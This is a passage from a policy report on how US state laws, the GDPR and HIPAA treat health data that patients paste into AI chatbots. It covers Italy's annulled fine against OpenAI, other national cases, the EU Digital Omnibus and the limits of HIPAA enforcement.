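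The bill also exempts information subject to the TEFCA exchange framework. It might therefore not cover blood test results that reach a chatbot through TEFCA, even though it would cover the same results if a user pasted them in.

### The cost of different rules in each state

Businesses object that they cannot sensibly run one national service under so many definitions. To follow all these laws, an AI provider must know where each user is, decide whether a sentence counts as health data there, and ask for the right kind of consent. The vetoed New York bill would have protected anyone physically present in the state, and Inside Privacy's *New York Governor Vetoes Restrictive Health Privacy Law* questioned how that could work for companies that do not routinely collect precise locations. If such a rule pushed a chatbot company to track its users more closely, it would partly defeat the purpose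 of a privacy law.

A large AI provider can avoid much of the difficulty of complying with different state laws by giving every user the protections of the strictest state. Many of the differences concern who may sue and how large the penalties are, and a company that complies does not need separate products to account for them. Compliance is harder for small health-app companies because they must pay for the same legal advice with much less revenue, and Washington State's law does not exempt them.

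Supporters of state laws can point out that these laws don't duplicate a general federal privacy law, because Congress hasn't passed one, and that a state can try a rule and correct it without much harm. Washington State let individuals sue, and the many lawsuits some had feared did not follow. New York's legislators dropped the waiting period after businesses objected. If Congress had written either rule for the whole country, it would have been much slower to learn from the result.

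The variation in state privacy laws is hardest on patients in states that have not passed one. If two people paste identical blood tests into the same chatbot, the one in Seattle can demand that the company delete every copy, while the one in a state without a privacy law must rely on the company's deletion policy. This difference will persist unless Congress overrides the state laws.

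## The GDPR and its use against chatbot companies

The European Union has one general privacy law, the GDPR, so a patient in Milan has largely the same rights over a blood-test report as a patient in Dublin. The law took effect in May 2018, more than four years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and lawmakers did not have to amend it to cover chatbots.

### Why the GDPR already covers AI providers

The GDPR protects personal data, which it defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The blood-test report qualifies because the patient's name is on it. It would almost certainly qualify without the name, since the birth date and insurance number together identify one person. A national identity number typed into a question about taxes also qualifies, though Washington's health act would not protect it.

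Most of the GDPR's duties fall on the controller, whoever decides why and how to process the data. The company behind a consumer chatbot decides how long to keep chats and whether to train on them, so it is normally a controller. If a hospital licenses the same model, the hospital is the controller and the AI provider is its "processor", which must follow the hospital's instructions. This resembles HIPAA's distinction between covered entities and business associates. But HIPAA does not cover an AI provider that processes data for its own purposes, whereas under the GDPR that provider has the full duties of a controller.

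Companies outside Europe must comply with the GDPR if they offer services, even free ones, to people in the EU. OpenAI argued that the law applied to it only once Europeans had discovered ChatGPT and started using it. Garante Privacy, Italy's data protection authority, rejected this argument in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). The Garante reasoned that offering a service is something a company does, and that OpenAI had offered a free and simple chatbot to the whole world from November 30, 2022.

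The patient has no duties under the GDPR, because the law exempts purely personal and household activities, but the exemption does not cover a company that provides the means for those activities. An AI provider also cannot avoid its duties by telling users not to enter sensitive details. A task force of European data protection authorities said in May 2024 that OpenAI should assume people will sooner or later type in personal data, and that it remains responsible for what it does with that data.

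### The blood-test report, duty by duty

A controller needs one of six legal bases for everything it does with personal data. An AI provider can use its contract with the user as the basis for answering questions. It usually relies on its "legitimate interests" for training, as OpenAI told the Garante it did. This basis doesn't require the user's agreement, but the company must have a lawful interest, must need the data to pursue it, and must show that the user's interests do not outweigh it. Users have a right to object, and many of the opt-out forms that AI providers offer in Europe stem from that right.

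Health data needs a further justification. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing it unless one of ten exceptions applies, and neither a contract nor a company's legitimate interests is among them. One exception covers medical care, but it requires a professional with a duty of secrecy. That leaves consumer chatbots mostly with explicit consent, which means the user expressly agrees to a stated use.

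A health app can ask for explicit consent when the patient signs up. A general chatbot has no obvious moment to ask, because the company doesn't know what the user will type. A patient who pastes in a medical report and asks for an explanation shows clearly enough what they want, and a court might accept that as consent to use the report to answer. Regulators usually expect a more formal statement. On a strict reading, a general chatbot would break Article 9 whenever a user mentioned an illness, but European authorities have not enforced it that way.

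Consent to training is much harder to find in the same message. A default training setting is not explicit consent under the GDPR, just as it is not under Washington's act. The EU's Court of Justice has also read Article 9 broadly. In a 2023 case about Meta, it held that the prohibition covers a whole set of data if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them. In 2024 it held that an online order for non-prescription medicines reveals health data. A store of chat histories looks much like the mixed set in the Meta case, so there is a strong argument that an AI provider breaks the GDPR if it trains by default on Europeans' medical chats without filtering them first.

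Under the GDPR's rule on purposes, a company must collect data for stated purposes and may not reuse it in ways incompatible with them. Explaining one patient's cholesterol result and improving a product for millions of other people are not closely related, and the sensitivity of the data also counts against reuse. AI providers name training as a purpose in their privacy notices from the start, so the compatibility test matters less. They still need a legal basis for training and, for the cholesterol result, an exception under Article 9.

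Under the GDPR, a company may keep data in identifiable form only as long as its purposes require, and it must be able to justify the period. This is stricter than HIPAA, which has no such limit, but the GDPR sets no maximum number of days or years. A company that needs 30 days to run its chatbot can therefore claim to need years if it adds training to its purposes. Whether a five-year period is lawful then depends almost entirely on whether the training is lawful.

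A controller must also secure the report in proportion to the risk. It must notify a regulator of a breach within 72 hours unless harm is unlikely, and must tell the patient if the risk is high. Unlike most American breach laws, the GDPR also regulates default settings, which may not open someone's data to an indefinite number of people without that person's intervention. A company that let search engines index shared chats would have to show that users had understood and chosen this, which is probably untrue of a patient who only wanted to send a link to a sister.

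The patient can ask for a copy of everything the company holds about them, and the company has one month to answer, or up to three for complex requests. The patient can also demand erasure if the company no longer needs the data, if the patient withdraws consent, or if the company had no right to process the data. People can sue for distress as well as financial loss, whereas Washington's act doesn't allow suits for distress. These rights are fairly easy to honour for a stored chat but become difficult to honour once the company has trained a model on it.

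### When the diagnosis belongs to someone else

When a patient tells a chatbot about their mother's diabetes, the mother has not consented, which is a problem under the GDPR as it is under Washington's act. The AI provider could claim a legitimate interest in answering, but that is not a valid basis for processing health data under Article 9. The GDPR also normally requires a company to inform people whose data it gets from someone else. The provider has no practical way to do this and is probably excused by an exception for disproportionate effort, but Article 9 has no comparable exception.

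Read literally, Article 9 would therefore forbid the chatbot to answer, but European courts have begun to read it more narrowly. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that Article 9 binds a search engine only within its powers and capabilities, which in practice means after someone asks it to remove a link. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne applied similar reasoning when it refused to stop Meta from training AI on public Facebook and Instagram posts. It held that the prohibition on processing sensitive details about third parties takes effect once the person concerned asks Meta to remove them.

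This solution is a poor fit for private chats because the right depends on a request from the person concerned. The mother in this example will almost certainly never learn that her diagnosis is in a chat history, so she won't know to make a request, whereas a woman named in a public post can at least find the post and object.

The exemption for household activities also does not apply at work. In August 2024 the Dutch data protection authority reported that an employee of a general practice had entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. The authority treats such incidents as data breaches for which the employer is responsible, much as HIPAA does when a nurse uses a personal account.

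### Does a trained model contain the report?

If an AI provider trains a model on the blood-test report and then deletes the chat, it may still hold the patient's data in the model. The scope of the patient's right to erasure depends on whether it does. This also affects other companies, because anyone who downloads and runs a model that contains personal data is processing that data and needs a legal basis for it.

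Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model contains no personal data. It reasoned that training breaks text into fragments and encodes mathematical relationships between them, so the finished model stores no record about any particular person. Researchers had extracted some training text from models, but the authority did not consider this decisive because such attacks could take disproportionate effort. On this view, a patient could exercise their rights over prompts and answers but not over the model. If a company broke the law when training a model, others could still lawfully use it.

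The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. It said that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and that authorities must decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone using any means they are reasonably likely to use could extract a person's data from it directly or obtain the data through queries. The company has to document why its model meets this test. If a company trained a model unlawfully and the model still contains personal data, an authority may order the company to retrain or even delete it. Companies that adopt someone else's model should make reasonable checks on how the developer trained it.

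The Board's argument is stronger. Hamburg inferred from how models work that they cannot hold a record, but the GDPR's definition of personal data depends on whether someone could identify a person from the information, which is partly determined by testing. The Board's approach is harder to apply, however, because "insignificant" has no numerical threshold and the company usually runs the tests itself. The opinion also expressly excluded sensitive data under Article 9, so it doesn't settle the case of the blood test.

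Later court rulings bear indirectly on whether AI models contain personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that data with names replaced by codes may be personal data for the company that holds the key but not for a recipient that cannot realistically identify anyone. Applied to models, this could mean that the same weights contain personal data for a developer that can search its training set but not for a clinic that only runs the model.

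Courts also examined what models store in two copyright cases in November 2025. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because the model did not store them. A week later, a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of well-known German song lyrics, since simple prompts could reproduce them. The Munich ruling weakens the claim that a language model can never store text. But song lyrics appear on many web pages, so a patient could not assume that the same reasoning covers a blood-test report that appears in only one chat.

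### Italy's case against OpenAI

On March 20, 2023, a software error showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations. It also exposed names, email addresses and the last four digits of payment cards. Garante Privacy, Italy's data-protection authority, said no more than 440 Italians were affected. On March 30, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The error had prompted the investigation, but the regulator also objected that OpenAI lacked proper notices, a legal basis for training and any check on users' ages. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from the country.

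In April the Garante offered to lift the order on nine conditions. OpenAI had to explain its training to users and to other people whose data it had collected. It had to let people object to this use of their data, and let them have their data deleted if it could not correct false statements about them. It also had to stop treating its contract with users as a legal basis for training and choose consent or legitimate interests instead. OpenAI chose legitimate interests, put up an opt-out form and restored the service by the end of the month.

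In its condition on legal basis, the Garante could have required consent, at least for health data, but it left the choice to OpenAI. The company chose the option that keeps most people's chats available for training. The lasting effect is that European users can refuse training, but OpenAI does not have to ask them first, as it might have had to if the Garante had insisted on consent.

The fine followed in November 2024, and the Garante announced it in December. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described it as the first under the GDPR for generative AI. The €15 million had three parts:

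- €9 million was for unclear privacy notices, failure to identify a legal basis for training in time, and missing age checks.
- €5.68 million was for mishandling a public information campaign that the Garante had ordered. OpenAI had arranged a newspaper interview and advertisements without first agreeing the content.
- €320,000 was for not reporting the March 2023 breach to the Garante. OpenAI had reported it to the Irish authority, which had no jurisdiction over the company at the time.

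The fine came to about 1.58% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue for 2023, and the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% for the more serious violations. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* reported that OpenAI called the fine "disproportionate".

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had chosen any legal basis for training on users' data before it launched ChatGPT, since the first draft of its assessment dated from February 2023. This finding is narrower than the claim in the Garante's own announcement, often repeated in news reports, that OpenAI had trained on the data without an adequate legal basis. The Garante expressly did not decide whether legitimate interests would have been adequate. Even if the fine had survived, it would not have established whether a company may train on a blood-test report that a user pastes into a chat.

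On March 18, 2026, Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the Garante's whole decision, including the fine and a new six-month information campaign, because the Garante no longer had the power to make it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country deals mainly with that country's data-protection authority when its processing affects people in several countries. OpenAI had no such establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so each national authority could act. It then set up an Irish subsidiary, which the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised on February 15, 2024, nine months before the Garante issued the fine.

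The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before that date, and it had sent only the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge found no legal basis for this distinction. An open case has to move to the new lead authority, whatever kind of violation it concerns, and only a final decision fixes jurisdiction. The court noted that other national authorities had already passed their files on OpenAI to Ireland. It did not consider OpenAI's nine other grounds of appeal, so no court has ruled on whether the company broke the law. The Garante has temporarily removed the decision from its website.

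The ruling is a reasonable application of the rules, but it shows how much a company can gain by choosing when and where to open an office. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) calls this choice a "strategic lever for risk management". The law firm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, but that could be slow. According to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026), an EU court ruled in January 2025 that the Irish authority had to investigate a May 2018 complaint about Meta's handling of sensitive data.

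### What regulators have won without fines

By March 2026 no other European authority had published a final decision about the launch of ChatGPT, though authorities in Spain, Poland, France and several German states had opened investigations in 2023. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) contrasts this with the changes that authorities obtained informally. OpenAI's privacy notice, training opt-out and age checks followed the Italian order within weeks or months, and according to the article, the company probably would not have made these changes voluntarily.

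Ireland's data-protection authority has also won changes this way. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. When it went ahead in May 2025, it gave users clearer notices and an easier way to object, and it removed some identifying details. The revised plan also covered training on the questions people put to Meta's chatbot. In August 2024 the authority asked Ireland's High Court to stop X from training its Grok chatbot on European users' public posts, and X agreed to stop permanently.

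Both cases were mainly about posts that anyone could read. They are useful precedents for getting a company to negotiate, but they do not settle what an AI provider may do with a private medical chat. Cross-Border Data Forum argues more broadly that agreements of this kind improve a particular company's practices without establishing the rules for everyone else.

### Smaller companies and other countries

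The Garante has been more successful against other chatbot companies than against OpenAI. Regulators in South Korea and Canada, which also have general privacy laws, have investigated some of the same companies.

| Case | Main findings | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, companion chatbot (Italy, 2023–2025) | No adequate legal basis, a deficient privacy notice and no effective age checks | Temporary ban, then a €5 million fine | Age checks, which the Garante still found inadequate; a separate inquiry into training |
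| DeepSeek (Italy, 2025) | Inadequate answers about its data practices; the company denied that EU law applied to it | Ban on processing Italian users' data | Ban still in force in March 2026 |
| Character.AI (Italy, July 2026) | Violations in handling data and protecting minors | €158,000 fine | The company was in bankruptcy by October |
| Lee Luda, chatbot made by Scatter Lab (South Korea, 2021) | Training on private messages without valid consent | 103.3 million won (about $93,000) | The company had already withdrawn the chatbot |
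| ChatGPT (South Korea, 2023) | Failure to report the March 2023 breach, which affected 687 people there | 3.6 million won (about $2,800) | Recommendations to prevent another breach |
| DeepSeek (South Korea, 2025) | Prompts sent to another company in China without consent | Recommendation to delete the prompts | The company stopped the transfers and added a training opt-out |
| ChatGPT (Canada, 2026) | Too much data collected, without valid consent | Recommendations only | OpenAI has begun making changes |

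The fines were small, and the bans had more effect. Multiplayer.it's *Il Garante della Privacy multa Character.AI per violazioni nella protezione dei dati* reported the €158,000 penalty on Character.AI, which held intimate conversations with very large numbers of young people. Such a fine would hardly deter a healthy company. By contrast, the DeepSeek order took a national market away from a company that refused to engage with the law. Banning a chatbot that millions of people rely on is much more awkward, and the Garante lifted its ban on ChatGPT within a month.

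The Lee Luda case is the closest to the blood-test report. Scatter Lab ran apps that analyzed people's relationships from private KakaoTalk messages they uploaded, often exchanges with a partner. It then used about 9.4 billion messages from some 600,000 users to build a chatbot that talked like a young woman. The company's privacy policy mentioned developing new services, but South Korea's regulator held that this was not valid consent to training a chatbot. Users had uploaded sensitive text, including other people's words, only to get the analysis. The regulator treated using it for a chatbot as a violation in itself and did not need to show that anyone had lost money.

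South Korea's case against DeepSeek deals most directly with the sharing of prompts. The regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts without their consent to Volcano Engine, a Chinese cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said the transfers were meant to improve security and the user interface. The regulator decided that this did not require the contents of prompts and told DeepSeek to have them deleted. Patients whose blood tests were among those prompts got a more specific remedy than any American law has yet given them, though they had to trust that Volcano Engine deleted the data.

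Canada's inquiry was the broadest. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) summarizes the findings that the federal regulator and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published on May 6. According to DWW's *Canadian Privacy Regulators’ Joint Investigation into ChatGPT Released*, the regulators examined OpenAI's training on users' conversations and on web text, and concluded that training early models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, had broken federal and provincial law. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that Canadians also faced obstacles when they tried to see, correct or delete their data.

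OIPC Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) notes that OpenAI had begun to take steps in response. The federal commissioner can't impose fines, so the finding's effect depends largely on the company's cooperation. The finding also came more than three years after OpenAI released GPT-4. But the Canadian authorities did decide whether the training had been lawful, a question the Garante avoided and the Roman court never reached.

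### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, while regulators were still arguing about how the GDPR applies to AI, the European Commission proposed to change it through the "Digital Omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* identifies two provisions that directly affect AI training. A new Article 88c would confirm that companies can rely on legitimate interests to develop and run AI systems. A new exception to Article 9 would cover health data and other sensitive details that end up in training sets.

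Governments have changed their minds about the first of these. In April 2026 the member states opposed it, and Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* described the matter as closed. But on October 21 the Council, which represents the governments, agreed a negotiating position that includes the provision, renumbered as Article 88bis (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

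*Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains that the Council's text would let a company use personal data to develop or operate an AI system on the basis of its legitimate interests. The company would have to take protective measures and respect people's right to object. Training sets could contain sensitive data only as an incidental residue. A company that found such data would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

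The privacy group noyb calls the plan "digital expropriation" and argues in *AI* (2026) that it would automatically legalise almost any use of personal data connected with AI, including chats and posts that people wrote decades ago. This seems overstated. Cornelißen points out that the balancing of interests would remain, because it is part of the legal basis to which the new article refers. But noyb is right that the safeguards the Council mentions, such as the right to object, already exist. Companies now have to argue that training on old chats is a legitimate interest, and under the plan a statute would support that argument.

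The change would therefore be modest for ordinary prompts, since AI providers already rely on legitimate interests. It could matter a great deal for the blood-test report. On the best reading of Article 9, a company currently needs explicit consent to train on the report. Under the new exception, an AI provider could say that it had set out to collect chats, not medical data, and had collected the report by accident.

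The argument that chatbot companies receive health data only incidentally is hard to sustain when OpenAI itself counts and advertises such use, reporting that health care makes up more than 5% of ChatGPT messages. The argument would be weaker still for a feature that invites people to connect their medical records. The duty to delete sensitive data a company finds might also reward companies that don't look very hard.

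White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council left the definition of personal data unchanged. However, it would add a rule that data with identifying details replaced by codes is not personal for a recipient that can't identify anyone. An AI provider could then pass coded medical chats to another developer, which might be free to train on them outside the GDPR. The GDPR would still bind the provider and anyone who later received the data and could work out whose it was.

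Patients would also hear less about breaches through official channels. Companies would have to report a breach to a regulator only if it posed a high risk, and they would have 96 hours to do so instead of 72. A leak of identifiable blood tests should still qualify as high risk. The March 2023 leak of chat titles, which led to the order against ChatGPT, might not have qualified, because the Garante rated that violation as minor.

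None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), although noyb lists Germany as supporting it. Germany's reported objections concerned cookies, trade secrets and the lack of an impact assessment more than AI training, so its vote is weak evidence of whether it would resist that part. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the institutions must then negotiate a common text. Parliament's political groups were still far from agreement in October, according to *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026).

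### What a general law changed

The clearest advantage of the GDPR over a sector law was speed. The Garante issued its order ten days after a software error, against a company with no office in Europe and a four-month-old product. HHS could not have issued such an order, because HIPAA did not cover OpenAI, and the FTC would first have needed a broken promise or a likely injury. Americans may also have benefited. OpenAI gave users everywhere a setting to turn off training on April 25, 2023, five days before the Garante's deadline for most of its conditions. The company had other reasons to offer the setting, but the timing suggests that the Italian order contributed to the decision.

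Because the GDPR applies broadly, European regulators also did not have to argue over whether a chatbot counts as a health product. OpenAI excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. If privacy law was part of the reason, it delayed both the benefits and the risks of the feature for European patients.

The GDPR did much less to settle what a company may do with the blood-test report after receiving it. The Italian cases against OpenAI, Replika and DeepSeek concerned notices, legal bases and age checks. They did not establish how long a company may keep a medical chat, or whether Article 9 allows the company to train on it. The law's text suggests fairly strict answers to both questions, but for most large American AI providers, the power to enforce those answers lies first with a single authority in Dublin. Until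 it rules, a European patient's best protection against training is much the same as an American's, which is to find a setting and switch it off.

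## What enforcement over stored personal data has achieved

If Congress extended HIPAA to AI providers, a patient who had pasted a blood-test report into a chatbot could complain to HHS's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces the law. The office often gets organisations to fix specific problems, but it rarely makes them pay, and it starts most of its own investigations after a breach.

### What happens to a complaint

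The HHS Office for Civil Rights received 30,256 HIPAA complaints in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on HIPAA Privacy, Security, and Breach Notification Rule*. It resolved 28,228 that year, including some from earlier years. It closed 62% of these without investigating, for example because HIPAA did not cover the organisation or the complaint came too late. In another 33%, it gave the organisation advice instead. It investigated only about 5%, and in half of those it found too little evidence of a violation.

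The office would currently close a complaint about a consumer chatbot at the start. If HIPAA covered the company, the office would most likely issue a letter of advice.

The office also opens investigations on its own initiative. It completed 797 of these in 2024, of which 785 began with a breach report. Counting both kinds, it finished 2,167 investigations and secured changes in 1,333. Only 22 cases ended in a payment, totaling $9.9 million. JD Supra (2019) reported that the office collected a record amount in 2018, almost $29 million, more than half of it from one settlement with the insurer Anthem.

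Enforcement can take years to produce a payment. Heritage Valley, a Pennsylvania health system, paid $950,000 in February 2024 in a case the office opened in October 2017. Providence Medical Institute, a doctors' organisation in California, reported ransomware attacks in April 2018 and received a $240,000 penalty in July 2024. Each case took more than six years, and in that time an AI provider could replace its models and rewrite its privacy terms several times.

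The office has also acted in cases that didn't involve a breach. It fined a New Jersey care home $100,000 for taking more than seven months to give a man his mother's records. Similar enforcement might help chatbot users if a company refused to give them copies of their stored chats.

People harmed by HIPAA violations are unlikely to receive compensation, because HIPAA doesn't let individuals sue. A 2009 law required HHS to write a rule, within three years, for sharing penalties with the people harmed. HHS now plans to propose that rule in November 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

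### Penalties that stop growing

The size of a HIPAA penalty depends on how much the organisation was at fault. The first two columns of figures below come from HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026). The last column comes from HHS's *Notification of Enforcement Discretion Regarding HIPAA Civil Money Penalties* (2019) and is not adjusted for later inflation.

| Fault | Penalty per violation | Published yearly cap | Yearly cap in the 2019 notice |
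|---|---|---|---|
| Did not know, and could not reasonably have known | $145 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $25,000 |
| Reasonable cause, without wilful neglect | $1,461 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $100,000 |
| Wilful neglect, corrected within 30 days | $14,602 to $73,011 | $2,190,294 | $250,000 |
| Wilful neglect, not corrected in time | $73,011 to $2,190,294 | $2,190,294 | $1,500,000 |

In 2019 HHS decided that it had misread the law and that Congress had meant lower caps on fines for the three less serious levels of violation. It said in a notice that it would apply the lower caps until it rewrote the regulation, which it still has not done. Mercer's *HHS adjusts 2026 HIPAA, certain ACA and MSP monetary penalties* (2026) points out that the published amounts therefore still contradict the notice. TeachPrivacy's *HIPAA Penalties Reduced* called the change a drastic cut in fines.

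The caps matter most for a company with a very large store of data, because each cap covers all violations of the same requirement in a calendar year. Under the 2019 notice, a hundred violations with reasonable cause reach the cap even at the minimum penalty of $1,000 each, and any more that year add nothing to the penalty. An organisation that breaks several requirements over several years can owe much more, which is how Anthem came to pay $16 million. But HHS normally settles for only a percentage of what it could impose, and asks the organisation to spend money on fixing the cause instead. That is reasonable for a struggling clinic, but even the highest cap would be a small expense for a company as large as OpenAI.

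### A small office with other duties

The number of investigators at the Office for Civil Rights fell from 111 in 2010 to 60 in 2022, according to HHS's *FY 2027 Budget in Brief*. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Announces Restructuring of Office for Civil Rights* put the office's full-time staff at 116 in May 2026, which would rise to 144 if Congress approves the proposed budget. These employees also enforce civil-rights and religious-freedom laws. The office's backlog grew from 6,532 cases to 21,936 in the year to September 2025. HHS describes this as a civil-rights backlog, so many of the cases may not concern HIPAA, but they take up the same employees' time.

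Staff cuts at the Office for Civil Rights in 2025 included employees in New York and California who had done much of the HIPAA work. Melanie Fontes Rainer, a former director of the office, told Report on Patient Privacy (2025) that the cuts could have a "severe impact" on its cybersecurity work. In February 2026 the office also began enforcing a separate law on addiction-treatment records without new funding, though its director said it had enough resources for the year. In March 2026 it added no new cases to its public list of breaches under investigation. It was unclear whether this was due to a staff shortage or a change of policy, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Trump Administration Proposes 12.5% Cut to HHS Budget for FY 2027*.

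The law also requires HHS to audit organisations periodically, even if nobody has complained. The office started no audits in 2024 because it lacked the money, and it issued no subpoenas. This would be a serious weakness in supervising AI providers. Patients can tell when a hospital has not sent a record, but someone would have to inspect an AI company's systems to find out whether it had trained a model on a blood-test report or kept a copy after deleting the chat.

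### Change Healthcare and the size of the store

Large breaches, which HHS defines as those affecting 500 people or more, have not become much more common since 2020, according to the yearly counts in the HHS Office for Civil Rights' *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information*. The number of people affected, however, has risen more than sixfold. The totals for 2020 and 2023 below come from Dissent's *HHS OCR Issues Annual HIPAA Reports to Congress* (2022) and Paubox's *OCR report confirms 113M affected by healthcare data breaches in 2023*.

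| Year | Large breaches | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 656 | Over 37 million |
| 2021 | 609 | About 37 million |
| 2022 | 626 | About 42 million |
| 2023 | 732 | 113 million |
| 2024 | 663 | 243 million |

Hackers caused 81% of the large breaches in 2024, and those breaches accounted for 99% of the people affected. More than 74,000 smaller breaches, often a letter or test result sent to the wrong patient, affected only about 341,000 people. These totals can count the same person more than once.

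One attack accounts for about 192 million of the 2024 total. The HHS report does not name the victim, but The HIPAA Journal identifies it as Change Healthcare, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group that passes claims and payments between health care providers and insurers. Without that attack the total would have been about 51 million, less than half the figure for 2023.

Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, described the attack to Congress in May 2024. On February 12, criminals used stolen login details to enter a remote-access system that lacked multi-factor authentication, a second check such as a code sent to a phone. According to Change's breach notice, they copied data between February 17 and February 20. On February 21, they released ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. UnitedHealth shut down Change's systems to contain the attack, and many hospitals and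 pharmacies could not process claims. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom, but a second criminal group later said it still had the data. Most affected patients had never knowingly dealt with Change.

HIPAA already applied in full to Change Healthcare, so coverage alone did not make the data safe. One weak login exposed the records of more than half the US population, which shows that the amount of data a company keeps matters as much as its defences. An AI provider that keeps years of chats from hundreds of millions of users is a similar target. A thief could take a patient's blood-test report along with everything else the patient had discussed.

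HHS announced an investigation on March 13, 2024, three weeks after the ransomware struck. None of the 22 payments HHS obtained that year came from the case. HIPAA ensured that patients would eventually hear about the breach, but the first letters went out only in late July. UnitedHealth put the cost of the attack at about $3 billion for 2024, far more than HHS has ever collected in a year under HIPAA. Even a company that ignores the risk of a HIPAA penalty therefore has strong reasons to avoid such an attack, but those reasons were not enough to get a second check added to that login.

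Contractors can also be slow to report a breach, and enforcement then depends on someone else noticing. In March 2026 HHS announced a settlement with MMG Fusion, which sells software to dental practices, over an incident that affected about 15 million people. The investigation began with a complaint that no one had reported the incident, according to *Recent HIPAA Enforcement Trends and Compliance Considerations*.

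### MD Anderson and the wording of the rules

HHS has also had difficulty defending a penalty in court. In 2012 a thief stole an unencrypted laptop containing information on 29,021 people from a faculty member at MD Anderson, a cancer centre in Texas. A trainee and a visiting researcher then lost unencrypted USB drives with information on about 5,600 more. HHS imposed a penalty of $4,348,000, which an administrative judge and an HHS appeals board upheld.

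MD Anderson was the first organisation to take a HIPAA fine to a federal appeals court, according to JD Supra. It won in January 2021. Oldham (2021), in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS*, gave four reasons for throwing out the penalty:

- HHS's regulation asked for "a mechanism" to encrypt records. MD Anderson had one, since it gave staff an encryption tool and trained them to use it, even though three people did not.
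- The rule against disclosing records covers an act that makes information known to someone outside the organisation. Losing a laptop to a thief is not such an act, and HHS could not show that any outsider had received the information.
- HHS had imposed no penalty on Cedars-Sinai, another hospital, after a burglar took an unencrypted laptop with information on more than 33,000 patients. It gave no good reason for treating MD Anderson differently.
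- Congress had capped penalties at this level of fault at $100,000 a year for each requirement, but HHS had charged $1.5 million a year for the disclosures alone. HHS conceded during the appeal that it could not defend more than $450,000.

The ruling binds only courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, but an AI provider's lawyers would cite its reading of "disclosure" anywhere. If hackers stole chats, the company could argue that it had disclosed nothing, and HHS would have to prove that the company's security was inadequate. A company that encrypts its stored conversations, as OpenAI does, would also satisfy a rule that requires only an encryption mechanism.

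The company would have a much weaker defence if it had chosen to send the text somewhere. Passing a blood-test report to an advertiser discloses it to an outsider. Making a shared chat available to search engines is probably disclosure too, if someone then reads it. Oldham noted that a company can disclose information without meaning to, for example by emailing it to the wrong person. The separate duty to notify patients of a breach covers information that a thief has acquired.

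HHS wrote the encryption rule and, as Oldham suggested, could have written a stricter one. That is a reason to accept the court's reading, even though it may seem too generous because a hospital that lets staff ignore its encryption policy has not protected anyone.

### The stricter rules that HHS and Congress have not finished

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule in December 2024. It would require multi-factor authentication, protection against malicious software, plans for responding to attacks and a more detailed risk analysis. It would also require organisations to encrypt electronic records, with limited exceptions, which would address much of the MD Anderson ruling. HHS estimated that compliance would cost about $9 billion in the first year.

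HHS has since moved the planned date for the final rule from May 2026 to July 2027 and listed the rule among its long-term actions. Davis Wright Tremaine expects HHS to adopt only the less controversial parts. If HHS keeps to the new date, a rule that expressly requires the missing check will come more than three years after the attack on Change.

The Senate unanimously passed the Health Care Cybersecurity and Resiliency Act around the end of September 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Senate passes healthcare cybersecurity bill after 190 million impacted by Change Healthcare*). The bill would have HHS require minimum protections such as multi-factor authentication, and would make companies tell patients how many people a breach affected. It also includes grants to help pay for the changes. House leaders did not tell Greig whether they would take it up.

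The American Hospital Association supported the bill but wanted clearer language on whether outside vendors must comply. Those vendors include AI providers that work for hospitals. The bill would probably not cover a company that only offers chatbots to consumers, even if it stores many blood-test reports.

### What researchers have measured

Economists have tried to measure the effects of data-protection laws by comparing places or periods with different rules, because counts of breaches and fines cannot show what companies would have done without a law. The best evidence on storage comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing company to compare its European customers with similar American ones. After the GDPR took effect, the European firms stored 26% less data and did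 15% less processing than the comparison would predict. The researchers estimated that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

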